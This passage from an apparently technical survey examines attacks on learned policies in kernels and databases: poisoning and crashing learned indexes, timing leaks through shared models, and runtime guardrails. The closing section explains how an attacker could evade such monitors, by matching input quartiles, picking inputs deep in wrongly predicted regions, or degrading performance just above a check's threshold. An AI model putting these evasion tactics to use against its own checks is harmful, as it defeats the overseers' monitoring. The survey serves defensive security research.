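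However, the looping program targeted the log and did not adapt to the scheduler's decisions. Someone attacking the model would watch how the scheduler responded and change the program accordingly.

### Crashing a learned index

Researchers have attacked learned components much more directly in databases. A database index records where to find the entry for a given key, such as a customer number, in sorted data. The usual kind, a B+-tree, works about equally well for any set of keys. A learned index uses a model to predict the position from the key. If the keys are 10, 20, 30 and so on, the position is the key divided by 10, and this formula can replace a large tree. Anyone who can add keys can make them irregular and therefore harder for the model to fit.

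Evgenios Kornaropoulos and colleagues published the first poisoning attacks on learned indexes in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (2020), in which they added keys to the data before training. Each new key moves all later keys up by one position, so a few additions can disturb the fit over a wide range. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) reports that prediction error increased by up to 24 to 70 times. The effect on speed is much smaller, because the index only has to search a wider area around the predicted position. A search that halves the area at each step needs about six more steps when the area is 70 times as large. These results are now dated because they concern the first learned indexes, which could not accept new keys once built.

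ALEX, a later design, can. It stores keys in a tree, and each node at the bottom has a linear model for its range of keys. When using a node's predictions takes too much computation, ALEX splits the node's range in half, regardless of how the keys are distributed within it. The node above holds a list of pointers to the nodes below. If the list has no spare pointers for the new node, ALEX doubles the list's length. Twenty doublings in a row make the list about a million times as long.

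Schuster and colleagues exploited this growth to crash ALEX within seconds, without needing to know how it had arranged its nodes. Their attack sampled 1,000 existing keys to estimate their distribution, inserted 10,000 consecutive keys below a random position, and repeated this until memory ran out.

The attack's success depended heavily on the data. *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, 2024) reports results for four datasets, using indexes of 10 million keys. On two of them, about 1,000 and 2,000 insertions were enough to crash machines with up to 384 GB of memory. On a third, the attack needed 63 million insertions to fill 64 GB and never filled 256 GB. On the fourth, 200 million insertions brought memory use to only about 5 GB.

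Yang and colleagues then found a more reliable attack, which inserts the same key repeatedly. Suppose a node covers keys from 10 to 20 and contains 200 copies of key 13. One more copy makes the node too inefficient, so ALEX splits it at 15. All 201 copies end up in the lower half, which is also too inefficient, so ALEX splits that at 12.5, and it keeps splitting because no split can separate identical keys. Between 423 and 692 insertions exhausted the memory of every machine on all four datasets. On a 256 GB machine, memory use grew by 0.84 GB per second after the last insertion, which would fill the memory in about five minutes.

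This attack works only if the database allows duplicate keys. Changing how ALEX handles costly nodes can prevent the attack but create a new weakness. Yang and colleagues modified ALEX to enlarge such nodes and retrain their models instead of splitting them. Inserting consecutive keys into the largest nodes then forced repeated retraining. When half of all requests were insertions, throughput fell by a factor of between 31 and 1,641 if the attacker knew the index or the approximate distribution of its keys. The often-quoted factor of 1,641 comes from this modified version of ALEX.

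### Poisoning before and after deployment

Jue found that adding 5% to 20% hostile keys before an ALEX index was built slowed lookups by at most 3%, which was within the measurement noise. Adding them in batches while the index was running slowed lookups by up to 2.8 times, because the insertions kept forcing ALEX to rearrange its nodes. By the end of the test, keys chosen at random often did as much damage as keys chosen with knowledge of the index's internal structure.

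Training offline would not necessarily protect a kernel, however. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) shows that a different index, the PGM-index, is vulnerable even before it is built. The PGM-index covers the keys with straight-line segments. In the paper's main tests, it used as few segments as possible while predicting every key's position to within 128 places. Poisoning 10% of the keys made the index up to 120 times larger.

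A rough calculation explains that number. Suppose an attacker inserts 257 consecutive keys into a sparse part of the data. The keys after them all move up by 257 places, while the key values hardly change. A line can be at most 128 places too high on one side of this jump and 128 too low on the other, or 256 in total, so the index has to start a new segment. The dataset had 200 million keys, so the attacker could add 20 million. That is enough for

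20,000,000 ÷ 257 ≈ 78,000

such jumps. The index had needed only 663 segments before the attack, and afterwards it needed 79,800. The increase was so dramatic mainly because the original index was so small. On the other five real datasets, the index grew by a factor of between 1.46 and 6.73.

The effect on speed was smaller still. Lookups slowed by at most 22%, while a B+-tree's lookup time barely changed. On the dataset with the 120-fold increase, a lookup in the poisoned index took 0.79 microseconds, about the same as in a B+-tree. The index was also still 13 times smaller than the tree. The attack therefore removed the learned index's speed advantage but did not make the index worse than a B+-tree. The attacker had to know all the legitimate keys and needed between one and 15 hours to prepare.

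Sato and colleagues note that a defender cannot simply filter out outliers, because the most damaging keys can lie next to legitimate ones. Misleading kernel data would be similarly hard to filter out because it is mostly accurate.

The crashes are less likely to happen in kernel models. ALEX and the PGM-index grow to fit their data, while LearnedCache has nine small tables and LinnOS has a fixed-size neural network. An attacker can make such a model less accurate but can't make it fill the memory. Sato and colleagues tested the recursive model index, which also has a fixed size, and found that it stayed at 0.19 MB under attack while its lookups slowed by up to 33%. Submitting keys to a database also takes almost no effort, and the database stores them all, whereas misleading a kernel's measurements takes real work.

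### What a shared model reveals

A model that adapts to every user's behaviour can leak information about one user to another. If one user's activity changes the model's decisions, another user may be able to detect the change by timing their own work.

Schuster and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on BAO, a learned query optimiser, using differences in timing to infer which queries other users had run. A database can usually carry out a query in several ways that give the same answer at very different speeds. BAO uses a neural network to predict how long each way will take, picks one, and learns from the measured time. A query that one user has run can therefore change how the database later runs the same query for someone else, and how long it takes.

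A single measurement may reveal little. In an invented example, an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a competitor has run a certain query. The query finishes quickly 80% of the time if the competitor has run it and 30% of the time otherwise. If it does finish quickly, the probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%.

Three independent clues of this strength would raise it to about 68%. The attacker could look for more clues in related queries, but each test query also gives BAO new training data and may blur the traces they are looking for.

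The other leak involved the PGM-index. When two users' keys are in the same index, one user's keys affect the segments that the other's lookups pass through. A user could time lookups of their own keys to learn about the distribution of the other user's keys without reading any of them.

The PGM-index comes with a proven limit on how slow a lookup can be, but this does not prevent the leak. The limit applies to the slowest case, while the leak depends on differences between cases that are all within the limit. The measurements by Sato and colleagues show how large such differences can be. On the dataset where poisoning had the greatest effect, an average lookup took 0.67 microseconds after they added random keys and 0.79 after they added carefully chosen ones. Suppose individual measurements vary by about 1 microsecond. The average of *n* lookups then varies by about 1/√*n*, so for the 0.12-microsecond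 difference to be four times as large as this error, an attacker needs

n = (4 ÷ 0.12)² ≈ 1,100

lookups, which take about a millisecond. Only a lookup time that did not depend on other users' keys would close the leak, and a learned index is fast because it adapts to the keys.

Databases can leak information through timing even without machine learning. In *RLS Side Channels*, Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023) studied databases in which several customers share a table and each may see only their own rows. The time a query takes can still reveal information about the hidden rows. Machine learning adds another possible leak, which can last longer because a model may keep traces of activity that has ended.

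A kernel model could leak in the same way. LinnOS, for example, bases the threshold between fast and slow reads on about an hour of everyone's disk traffic. Nobody has tested it, but a program that started later could send timed sequences of requests, follow each with a read marked as urgent, and note which urgent reads the kernel refused. The pattern of refusals might show that the drive had been busy during that hour, though probably not who was using it.

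It is also unclear whether such a leak would violate any of Linux's security guarantees. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, users without administrator rights can keep their stored data, memory and process activity private from other such users. For process activity, the documentation refers to a ban on tracing other users' processes. A statistical hint about past disk traffic may fall outside that protection.

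### Predictors in processors

Processors have long contained branch predictors, small components that learn from every program they run. When a program reaches a branch, a point where it can continue in one of two ways, the predictor guesses which way it will go based on what happened before. The processor starts working ahead on that guess and discards the work if the guess was wrong.

A textbook branch predictor keeps a counter from 0 to 3 for each branch. The counter goes up when the program takes the branch and down when it doesn't, and the processor predicts "taken" at 2 or 3. Two contrary outcomes are enough to reverse the prediction, even when the counter is at 0 or 3. The table of counters is small, so branches in different programs can share a counter. When they do, one program's behaviour changes the predictions for the other.

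In January 2018, Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and others published Spectre, an attack that exploits the processor's branch predictor. The attacker's program trains the predictor to guess wrongly in a victim program, so the processor briefly runs instructions that the victim should not have reached. The processor then cancels the results, but the instructions have already changed which data is in its cache. The attacker can work out some of the victim's secret data by timing memory accesses.

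Spectre attackers can train a shared predictor through ordinary behaviour alone, without being able to read or write its contents, and observe the effects indirectly. The same conditions would exist for a shared model in a kernel, and the preprint *Learned Systems Security* explicitly makes the comparison with shared hardware.

Spectre is dangerous because a wrong guess makes the processor run the wrong instructions with the victim's access to memory. A wrong guess about which page to evict causes a delay, but it doesn't give any program access to data it couldn't already read. Kernel models would also usually be harder for an attacker to train precisely than a branch predictor. The predictor's counter responds to two outcomes at a known branch, while the running average described earlier needs 69 observations to move halfway to a new value. A model with many features mixes the attacker's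 data with everyone else's.

Attacks on processor caches are a closer parallel for leakage. The usual attack finds out which data is in the cache. *CacheQuery* (2019) describes others that exploit the state of the replacement policy, the record that a cache keeps to decide what to evict next. This state can change even when the cached data does not, and one attack used it to get past monitors that watch for cache misses. A learned eviction policy in a kernel would keep a richer record of past accesses, so it could leak more, and an administrator who watched only for unusual numbers of misses might not notice. These hardware policies follow fixed rules, though, so this type of leak does not depend on machine learning either.

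### How strong the evidence is for each kernel task

The table below grades the evidence for attacks on each kernel task. "Demonstrated" means that someone has deliberately misled a learned policy in a running kernel, and no task has this grade. "Similar system" means that someone has done so to a comparable component, such as a hand-written classifier or a learned policy on a test network. "Argued only" means that the evidence is limited to reasoning about the design, even if ordinary workloads have caused related problems.

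| Kernel task | Grade | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing processor time | Similar system | The 2007 attack fooled Linux's hand-written test for interactive programs |
| Moving tasks between cores | Argued only | Other processes can change the model's inputs, but nobody has tested whether this misleads it |
| Evicting pages | Argued only | Attackers evict pages from ordinary caches by filling them, without misleading a model |
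| Fetching file data early | Argued only | Two databases sharing a drive confused KML's model by accident |
| Placing pages in fast memory | Argued only | Busy programs take more than their share under Linux's conventional rules |
| Predicting slow disk reads | Argued only | LinnOS can misjudge reads after an ordinary change in workload |
| Controlling network congestion | Similar system | An adversary with full control of an emulated link slowed two learned controllers |
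| Keeping users' activity private, in any of these tasks | Similar system | BAO and the PGM-index leaked information between users of a database |

The flaw in the 2005 decision-tree scheduler does not count towards the grade for processor time, because a user could exploit it without misleading the model.

Two of the "argued only" tasks are close to a higher grade. KML's failure happened on a real kernel, but nobody caused it deliberately. LinnOS has the shifting threshold described earlier, and the slides *Guardrails for OS Policies* add that noise can make the model's output unstable. An attacker could try to cause either problem deliberately.

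Some of the missing experiments would require few resources. The code for Venus is public, and Mao and colleagues ran it on a virtual machine with eight processor cores. A researcher could train the scheduler in an hour or two, then run an ordinary user's program that varies its system calls and sleep times, and measure how much processor time the program receives. If some pattern reliably gave the program more than its share or made the log lose events, scheduling would become the first task with a demonstrated attack.

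## Does a separate model for each application remove the risk?

Most of the attacks described so far need a shared model, one that learns from programs that do not trust each other and makes decisions for all of them. The oldest proposed defence is to give each application its own model. Zhang and Huang, who first described the page-eviction attack, suggested it, and Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani repeated it in one sentence of their 2021 survey. Neither paper includes a detailed design or a test of one. The reasoning is that if a model learns from one application and makes decisions only for that application, an attacker's data cannot change the weights used for any other application.

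### What separation stops

In the earlier running-average example, an attacker with 20-millisecond requests raised the shared estimate from 2 to 7.4 milliseconds. If each application has its own estimate, the attacker's estimate settles at 20 milliseconds and the others stay at 2. This holds however many requests the attacker sends, as long as they do not slow down the other applications' requests.

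Separate models also prevent the two tricks for switching a model on or off, because both relied on pooled samples. They also keep traces of one user's past activity out of any model that another user can probe.

To get these benefits, a kernel has to give each application its own buffer, its own accuracy count and a guaranteed share of training time, as well as its own model. If the models shared a single buffer like KMLib's, then in dropping mode a flood of requests from the attacker would overwrite the victim's samples before the trainer reached them. The victim's model would not be trained on the attacker's data, but it might learn very little because so many of its own samples were lost.

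### Dividing the machine between applications

When memory is full, the kernel has to take a page from some application. Separate models can rank the pages within each application, but they do not determine which application should lose one.

Comparing the models' scores directly would be a mistake. LearnedCache's models predict reuse within a set time, which Qi bases on the average stay of a page in the cache for each workload. Suppose it is 10 seconds for one application and 100 seconds for another, and that accesses arrive at random at a steady rate *r*. The chance of reuse within time *h* is

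p = 1 − e^(−rh).

A page with a score of 70% is then accessed about 0.12 times a second in one application and about 0.012 times a second, a tenth as often, in the other.

An attacker could exploit such a comparison by poisoning only its own model so that its pages receive inflated scores. The attacker would reread each of its pages soon after the kernel evicted it, so that nearly every training example was labelled "reused". If the attacker's pages then all scored 95% and the victim's scored between 40% and 90%, a kernel that always evicted the page with the lowest score would evict only the victim's pages.

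Cloud computing offers a tested example of one model per program, though outside the kernel and from 2022. In serverless computing, customers upload small functions and the provider decides how much processor time and memory each gets. Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms*, are a different team from the researchers of the same surnames mentioned earlier. They gave each function its own learning agent. Apart from a penalty for forbidden or erratic actions, the agent's reward was

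reward = α × S × 2 + (1 − α) × (processor use + memory use),

where *S* is 1 if the function meets its target response time and falls towards 0 as it gets later, and each use is the fraction of the allotted resource that the function consumes. The 2 is the number of resources.

With α at 0.5, an agent receives a reward of 1.4 when its function meets its target while using 40% of each resource. The agent can raise that reward by reducing the allotment until the function uses a larger share of it. If a function uses its whole allotment, even wastefully, and still meets its target, the agent receives the maximum reward of 2 and has no reason to reduce the allotment. Unlike a cloud customer, who usually pays for wasted resources, a process on a shared kernel usually isn't charged for them.

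Giving each application a fixed amount of memory removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, because its model chooses only among its own pages and inflated scores gain it no extra memory. Qi tested LearnedCache this way, with 10 gigabytes of memory for a 100-gigabyte database. But fixed limits leave memory idle when an application does not need its share. Qiu and colleagues, who built the per-process prefetcher, point out that if applications choose their own strategies, the kernel no longer has the overall information needed to optimise across them.

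Linux has recently adopted a compromise for processor time. In the patch letter *sched_ext*, the kernel developer Tejun Heo (2026) proposed letting each application domain run its own scheduler while a parent scheduler sets how much processor time each one gets. Each domain is a control group, or cgroup, a set of processes that Linux limits and accounts for together. The domains can nest up to four levels deep, and the kernel checks that a scheduler handles only its own tasks. According to *History log of /linux/kernel/sched/ext/sub.c* (Heo and Torvalds, 2026), the feature was complete in time for Linux 7.3, and a parent can now assign particular cores to a group and take them back.

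These schedulers don't have to use machine learning, but an application could load one that does for its own tasks without exposing other applications to the model's mistakes. The parent scheduler would still have to be trustworthy, and if it learned from the behaviour of all the groups, it would again be a model they share.

### Interference through shared hardware

A model that learns from one application still learns from measurements taken on a shared machine. In *Is Intelligence the Right Direction in New OS Scheduling for Multiple Resources*, Dou, Liu and Xiao (2025) ran a service called Moses on six cores with ten slices of the processor's cache. When they took away one slice, its response time rose from 34 to 4,644 milliseconds, about 137 times as long. They removed the slice deliberately, but on a machine that did not reserve cache for each service, another program that used a lot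 of cache might cause a similar jump. A model trained only on Moses would still learn from that jump, because it would be an accurate measurement of Moses.

Separate policies also affect each other through the disk. Zussman and colleagues ran a database and a file-search program in two cgroups and gave both programs the eviction rule that suited the database. Although the rule did not suit the file search, it got faster too, because the database was now using the disk less. An attacker could slow the disk for everyone by making its own caching worse.

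In the same system, one group can also influence another's data without contention. Linux assigns each page in the page cache to one cgroup, but processes in other groups can read it. When they do, Linux updates the page's record and may change its place in the owner's lists. The access does not count towards the reader's memory limit. If a per-application model used those records, an attacker could feed data to the victim's model by reading the same file, such as a common software library. A filter that ignores outside accesses would prevent this. LearnedCache has one, which Qi added to make the experiments reproducible.

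In the serverless experiments, interference between agents kept them from learning a stable strategy, even with no attacker. An agent training alone on the platform settled on one after about 300 rounds. When several functions shared the platform, each with its own agent, the agents never settled, because each was adapting to the others as they adapted to it. The slowest 1% of responses took up to 4.6 times as long.

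The researchers solved this by giving each agent summary figures about the rest, such as the total resources allotted to other functions and how well those functions were meeting their targets on average. This brought performance back to within 10% of what an agent achieved alone. But through these summaries, one customer's functions can again affect the inputs to other customers' agents. Suppose 20 functions all meet their targets, and an attacker adds 20 that take five times as long as their targets allow. The average score falls from 1 to about 0.6 for every agent on the platform. Nobody has tested whether this would lead the agents to make bad decisions.

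### What counts as an application?

The kernel has no single definition of an application, so a designer has to choose the boundary between one application and another. The table lists four choices and their weaknesses. The weaknesses follow from how Linux works, and nobody has tested them in attacks.

| One model for each | Who can create another | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Any process | Many processes end before their model has learned anything |
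| Program file | Anyone who can copy a file | Two users running the same program train the same model |
| User account | Normally an administrator | A malicious program shares a model with everything else its user runs |
| Control group | Normally an administrator or container software | Someone has to sort the processes into groups correctly |

Keeping a separate model for each program file still leaves a risk. If the victim runs a popular database program, an attacker can start their own instance of it and send it misleading requests, and the kernel will update the victim's model with the results.

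Giving each process its own model causes another problem, because an attacker can easily start more processes. If the kernel gives each model an equal share of processor time, an attacker competing with four honest applications gets 20% of the time with one process and 80% with sixteen. The attacker can also escape a bad record by starting a new process, which gets a new model. Cgroups limit both tricks because the kernel can set the share for the whole group.

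However, group membership can change, and the kernel has to track those changes. Heo (2026) reported in July, in another patch letter titled *sched_ext*, that a task moved from one group to another kept its old scheduler. After deleting that scheduler, the kernel could keep using memory it had already freed, which is a dangerous kind of bug. The fix went into Linux 7.3. A system of per-group models would also have to handle such moves correctly, or a process could keep training the model of a group it had left.

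One group can also be blamed for a problem that another caused. The Linux 7.3 code reserves some of each core's time, 2% by default, for tasks whose own scheduler has no access to the core they need. In August Heo noted that one group could flood this reserve until another group's task timed out, and that the kernel would then remove the scheduler of the group that had been waiting. The kernel now removes the scheduler whose tasks have recently used most of the reserve on that core. Similarly, when a per-application model performs badly, the cause may be another application.

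### The cost in memory, training and data

The memory cost of separate models is small. LinnOS's neural network takes 68 KB of kernel memory, according to Mohammadi Safarzadeh and Ghasr Loghmani. LinnOS trains one model per drive, but if a kernel kept a network of that size for each of 500 applications, the total would be

500 × 68 KB = 34 MB,

which is negligible on a server. LearnedCache's weights and range boundaries take less than 1.5 KB, so 500 sets would fit in under 1 MB. The bookkeeping costs more than the models do. The framework underneath LearnedCache uses between 0.4% and 1.2% of a group's memory to keep track of its pages, or up to about 120 MB for a 10-gigabyte group.

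Training a separate model for each application takes more computing time. LinnOS takes 15 to 20 minutes to train one model. At that rate, training 500 models one after another would take at least 125 hours, though each would probably train faster because it would have less data.

The shortage of data is the harder problem. An hour of recording at 113 requests a second, as in LinnOS's lightest test workload, gives roughly 407,000 examples. Divided equally among 500 applications, each model gets about 810. The network has 31 inputs, 256 hidden units and 2 outputs, which makes

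(31 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 2 + 2) = 8,706

parameters, more than ten for every example. To give each model as much data as the shared one, the kernel would have to record for 500 hours, or three weeks. On the busiest workload each application would get about 94,000 examples in an hour, which might be enough. Real applications are not equally busy, though, and the quiet ones would get almost nothing. The LDOS team, writing for SIGOPS, counts the need for large amounts of data among the drawbacks of learned policies in general.

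A new application also starts with an untrained model. LearnedCache avoids this by training each model on an earlier run. That works for a database that an administrator sets up once and runs for months, but not for a program that somebody starts for the first time and runs for two minutes. Such a program needs a conventional rule until its model is ready, and many programs on an ordinary computer might never run long enough to have one.

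### Side channels remain

Separate models would leave side channels open, as Zhang and Huang warned. The attacks in *Eviction Notice* work on the page cache without any model. Zussman and colleagues also deliberately let cgroups keep sharing cached pages, so that two programs using the same file don't have to load it twice.

Separate models could even leak a little information. If an application runs slowly until its model has trained, anyone who can time it, for instance by sending requests to a web server, might be able to estimate how long the application has been in use.

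### Does it help to train inside the kernel?

The survey's other suggestion was to put the whole learning system in the kernel, which would mean using less powerful models. The survey was responding to the open system call in the 2005 scheduler.

Moving training into the kernel does fix that flaw, because it removes both the user-space training program and its interface as targets. When training happens in user space, a program outside the kernel collects the data, fits the model and sends back weights or recommendations. An attacker who took over that program could send back anything. An attacker who found a hole in the interface, as in the 2005 design, would not need to take over the program.

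Poisoning remains possible wherever the trainer runs, because the samples still come from the behaviour of ordinary processes. The survey's conclusion lists the security of systems that span kernel and user space and the use of data from processes that may be malicious as separate problems.

Training in the kernel also creates a security risk. A bug in a user-space trainer may crash one program, but the same bug in kernel code can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it.

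Current designs are mostly moving work out of the kernel instead. Dubeyko describes LiteFlow, a 2022 network-traffic system that makes fast predictions in the kernel but adjusts its model in user space. Dubeyko's proposed Linux library moves the predictions to user space too, so the channel that carries recommendations back into the kernel is worth protecting. Protecting it is a more familiar security problem than poisoning, because an administrator could restrict access with ordinary permissions.

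### Sharing some of the learning

Some designs fall between one model for all applications and one for each, sharing part of what they learn across applications. *Reclaimer* (2023), a cloud system that assigns processor cores to the small services that make up a larger application, uses the same parameters to process every service's measurements. It can therefore handle a changing number of services without training a new model for each. Dou and colleagues considered both one global model and one per application, and chose several models divided by task. One predicts how many cores and how much cache a service needs, and another predicts how much the service would slow down with less. All services share these models, which the researchers trained offline on a large collection of common services. A further model keeps learning on the live machine, and it is the one an attacker could try to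 poison.

A shared base with individual adjustments would ease the shortage of data. In a simple version, the kernel's estimate for an application is

(n × x + k × m) ÷ (n + k),

where *x* is the average of the application's own *n* observations, *m* is the shared estimate, and *k* sets how much weight the shared estimate carries. A new application relies entirely on *m*, and its own data gradually take over.

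The safety of this design depends on where *m* comes from. Suppose an attacker has pushed the shared estimate to 7.4 milliseconds, the victim's true average is 2, and *k* is 100. The victim's estimate starts at 7.4, falls to 4.7 after 100 observations and reaches about 2.5 after 900. Poisoning would therefore do the most harm to new and short-lived programs. If engineers fit the base offline to trusted recordings and then freeze it, an attacker can distort only the adjustment for its own application. If they refresh the base with data from live applications, they need to limit how much any one user can contribute.

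Grouping by trust level is simpler. The kernel keeps one model for all the programs that belong to one customer, or for the system's own services, and never mixes data between groups. If the 500 applications in the example were divided equally among ten customers, each model would learn from about 40,700 examples an hour instead of 810, and the ten models would take 680 KB. A malicious customer could poison only the model that served its own programs. One compromised program can still mislead the model for its whole group, so a customer who runs both a public web server and a private database might want to put them in separate groups.

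The survey describes Exein, a security system for small Linux devices. The manufacturer sorts programs into classes by type, writes a tag into each program file when building the device's software, and trains a model offline on the normal behaviour of each class. The models are used to detect malware, not to allocate resources. Monitoring the programs adds a heavy load. The approach suits a device whose software the manufacturer chooses in advance, but not a server where users install their own programs, because nobody there can assign the tags.

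Each group can have its own hand-written rule instead of a learned one. When Zussman and colleagues gave their database and their file search different hand-written eviction rules, performance improved by 49.8% and 79.4% over standard Linux. Qi compared LearnedCache with hand-written rules on six standard database workloads. The more accurate learned policy beat the best hand-written rule by about 13% on the two most write-heavy workloads, but on three read-heavy ones, the best hand-written rules matched it or did slightly better. For applications like those three, an administrator could get most of the speed from a hand-written rule, which has no training data for an attacker to poison.

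## Can checks at run time catch a misled model?

A kernel can also monitor a learned policy and switch to a conventional rule when the policy performs badly. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019), Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues proposed this for models that learn on a live system. A simple rule known to be safe would take over whenever the system entered an unsafe state. In 2025 Saxena and colleagues turned the idea into a general design for kernels. Each of their guardrails pairs a property the system should have with an action to take if it doesn't. They hope guardrails will ease worries about both adversarial applications and ordinary mistakes, but they tested them only on an ordinary mistake.

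### Six properties and four actions

| Property | What the kernel checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution inputs | Current inputs resemble the training data | Each feature has a similar range and similar quartiles |
| Robust decisions | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | A congestion controller does not overreact to noisy measurements |
| Outputs within bounds | The decision is a legal one | A prefetcher stays within a process's memory limit |
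| Decision quality | The decisions work well enough | A learned eviction policy gets more hits than random eviction |
| Overhead | Predictions save more time than they cost | A disk predictor speeds up reads by more than it delays them |
| Fairness and liveness | Every process gets its share and its turn | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Hand-written policies can fail some of these checks too. Saxena and colleagues note that current kernels can take hundreds of milliseconds to handle a page fault, which occurs when a process tries to use a page that the kernel has not yet made available to it. They expect learned policies to face stricter standards anyway, as driverless cars do.

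When a check fails, the kernel can take one or more of four actions. It can log the inputs and the system's state, which gives developers an early warning but doesn't fix the problem. It can replace the learned policy with a fallback. It can have the model retrained offline on newer data. It can also deprioritise or even kill a task to free resources for the others. Saxena and colleagues consider this last action drastic and would use it only where no fallback is feasible.

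A developer writes a guardrail in a small special-purpose language, specifying a trigger, a rule and actions. The trigger sets when to check the rule, either at regular intervals or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. The rule is a condition to test, such as "latency is at most 20 milliseconds", and the actions run if it fails. The framework compiles the guardrail into a monitor that runs inside the kernel, as an eBPF program or a kernel module. Some rules need data from many parts of the kernel, so kernel code writes named values to a small shared store that monitors can read.

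Much of this is still a plan. Saxena and colleagues list seamless compilation and low-overhead tracking of system-wide measurements among the open problems in the slides for their talk. They also suggest testing robustness at every prediction by running the model again on a slightly altered input, which would roughly double the time spent on predictions.

### The LinnOS experiment

Saxena and colleagues tried one guardrail on LinnOS, which accepts a disk read only if it predicts that the drive will answer quickly. They added code to LinnOS that records the rate of false submits, the accepted reads that turn out to be slow. Once a second, the monitor checks that

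false-submit rate ≤ 0.05.

If the rate is higher, the monitor sets the variable "ml_enabled" to false. LinnOS checks that variable before using a prediction, so from then on the kernel handles reads by its default policy.

Their graph plots a moving average of disk latency with and without the guardrail. Partway through, the false-submit rate exceeds the limit, the monitor switches the model off, and average latency falls below that of the unguarded LinnOS. Saxena and colleagues do not state the size of the improvement or name the workload. The experiment is good evidence that a simple monitor can detect when a model is performing badly and that switching it off can help. The model's predictions were poor, but no program was trying to deceive the model or the monitor.

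The 5% limit is close to LinnOS's normal error rate, which Hao and colleagues measured at up to 5.7% on ordinary workloads. If both teams calculate the rate the same way, at least one of those workloads would fail the check without any attack. Where the right limit is unclear, Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and letting the system tighten it automatically.

The rule also ignores needless refusals, so it would leave the model on even if an attacker pushed it into refusing every urgent read.

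### Other safeguards and their results

The most thorough tests of such checks come from *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), an older framework for small learning programs that manage Microsoft's cloud servers. These programs run outside the kernel, in user space, beside customers' virtual machines. SOL tests each measurement before the model learns from it, assesses the model's accuracy, rejects predictions that are too old, and separately monitors the effect on customers or on the server. If accuracy is poor, SOL replaces the predictions with cautious defaults but lets the model keep learning so that the model can recover.

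One of the programs decides when to run processor cores faster than normal. Wang and colleagues deliberately broke its model so that it always chose the highest speed. On a workload limited by the disk, where extra processor speed is useless, power use rose by 268% without the accuracy check and by 18% with it. In another test, 5% of the measurements were impossibly high or low, and performance fell by 17% unless SOL discarded them. Discarding impossible values would do little against poisoning with accurate measurements.

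SOL's closest test to an attack used a workload chosen to be hard to learn. A Java program repeatedly ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80, while another of SOL's learning programs decided which of the Java program's memory to move to a slower tier. The goal was to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. The learning program met this goal 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with them. The safeguards helped a lot, but a workload that only alternated between running and sleeping still made the learning program miss its goal 10% of the time.

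Saxena and colleagues object that each of SOL's checks belongs to a single learning program, and that developers must write much of the checking code themselves. These checks cannot easily cover goals, such as fairness, that depend on several policies.

Bounds checks are the easiest to get right, because the kernel can compare a decision with a list of legal ones. *AKTS* (2026) describes a system that switches between scheduling policies inside Linux. In a test with the system pointed at an empty policy slot, all 60,217 decisions fell back to Linux's default choice of core, and nothing crashed. But a misled model will usually make a choice that is legal but bad for someone, and a bounds check would not catch it.

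Another approach is to judge each prediction before using it. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues tested this on the disk predictor Heimdall in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (2026). They measured how far each read's features were from the average of the training data. If the distance exceeded that of 90% of the training examples, they ignored the prediction and sent the read to two drives at once. With one distance measure, they flagged about 5% of reads, and the latency that only one read in a thousand exceeded fell by 56%. With another, they flagged 17% of reads, and that latency fell by 57%. They see the method as a complement to guardrails, for cases where developers cannot easily define good behaviour.

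In *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, Bogdan (2026) then tested whether the flagged predictions were the wrong ones by comparing nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, including both distances, on 57 recorded workloads. Each method's score was the chance that it assigned higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong prediction than to a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The nine methods had median scores between 0.46 and 0.52. Bogdan's rebuilt version of the distance method cut the same latency by only 3% to 24%, though on different drives.

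Heimdall's errors came mostly from a bias towards labelling reads slow, not from unfamiliar inputs. The model typically labelled 52% of reads slow when 30% were, and 73% of its mistakes were fast reads labelled slow. The false-submit rule for LinnOS would not count those mistakes.

A simple table of recent results did better, with a median score of 0.68. For each combination of read size, waiting data, age of the oldest waiting request and recent quiet on the drive, the table stores an estimate *q* of how often such reads are slow. After each read, the kernel would update it by

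q ← q + (outcome − q) ÷ 64,

where the outcome is 1 for a slow read and 0 for a fast one. This favours checks on results over checks on inputs. But the table is itself a shared model that learns online, so an attacker could try to poison it. If *q* is 0.05, 41 slow reads in a row in the same category raise it above 0.5. The attacker would have to make small reads slow on a drive that looks idle, which is difficult but perhaps possible by aiming them at one busy chip.

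### Staying within the limits

An attacker who knows or guesses a check's rules can choose behaviour that satisfies them. For example, a check might compare the quartiles of incoming data, the three values that divide it into four equal groups, with those of the training data. If an attacker spreads its requests so that a quarter of them fall into each group of the training data, the quartiles stay the same however many requests it sends.

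Checking features one at a time also misses unusual combinations. The attack on LinnOS suggested earlier combines a short queue with slow recent reads. Each is common on a flash drive, so checking their ranges separately would miss the attack. Comparing combinations of features with the training data might help, but Bogdan's results suggest that even this is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

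*MANTA* (2026), a learned system that places pages in fast or slow memory, similarly warns that a model can lose its usefulness even when no single feature changes obviously. It cites guardrails as a way to trigger a fallback or retraining, but leaves automatic detection to future work.

A robustness check catches inputs close to the point where the model's output changes. An attacker can evade the check by choosing an input further inside a region where the model is consistently wrong.

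Quality checks are harder to evade because they measure results, but an attacker can still do damage if the standard is low. Suppose 80% of requested pages are normally in memory under a learned eviction policy, and 30% would be under random eviction. An attacker could lower the hit rate to 31%, and the policy would still pass the example check in the table above. Comparing the policy with the kernel's usual rule would be stricter, but the kernel would have to estimate how that rule would have performed on the same requests.

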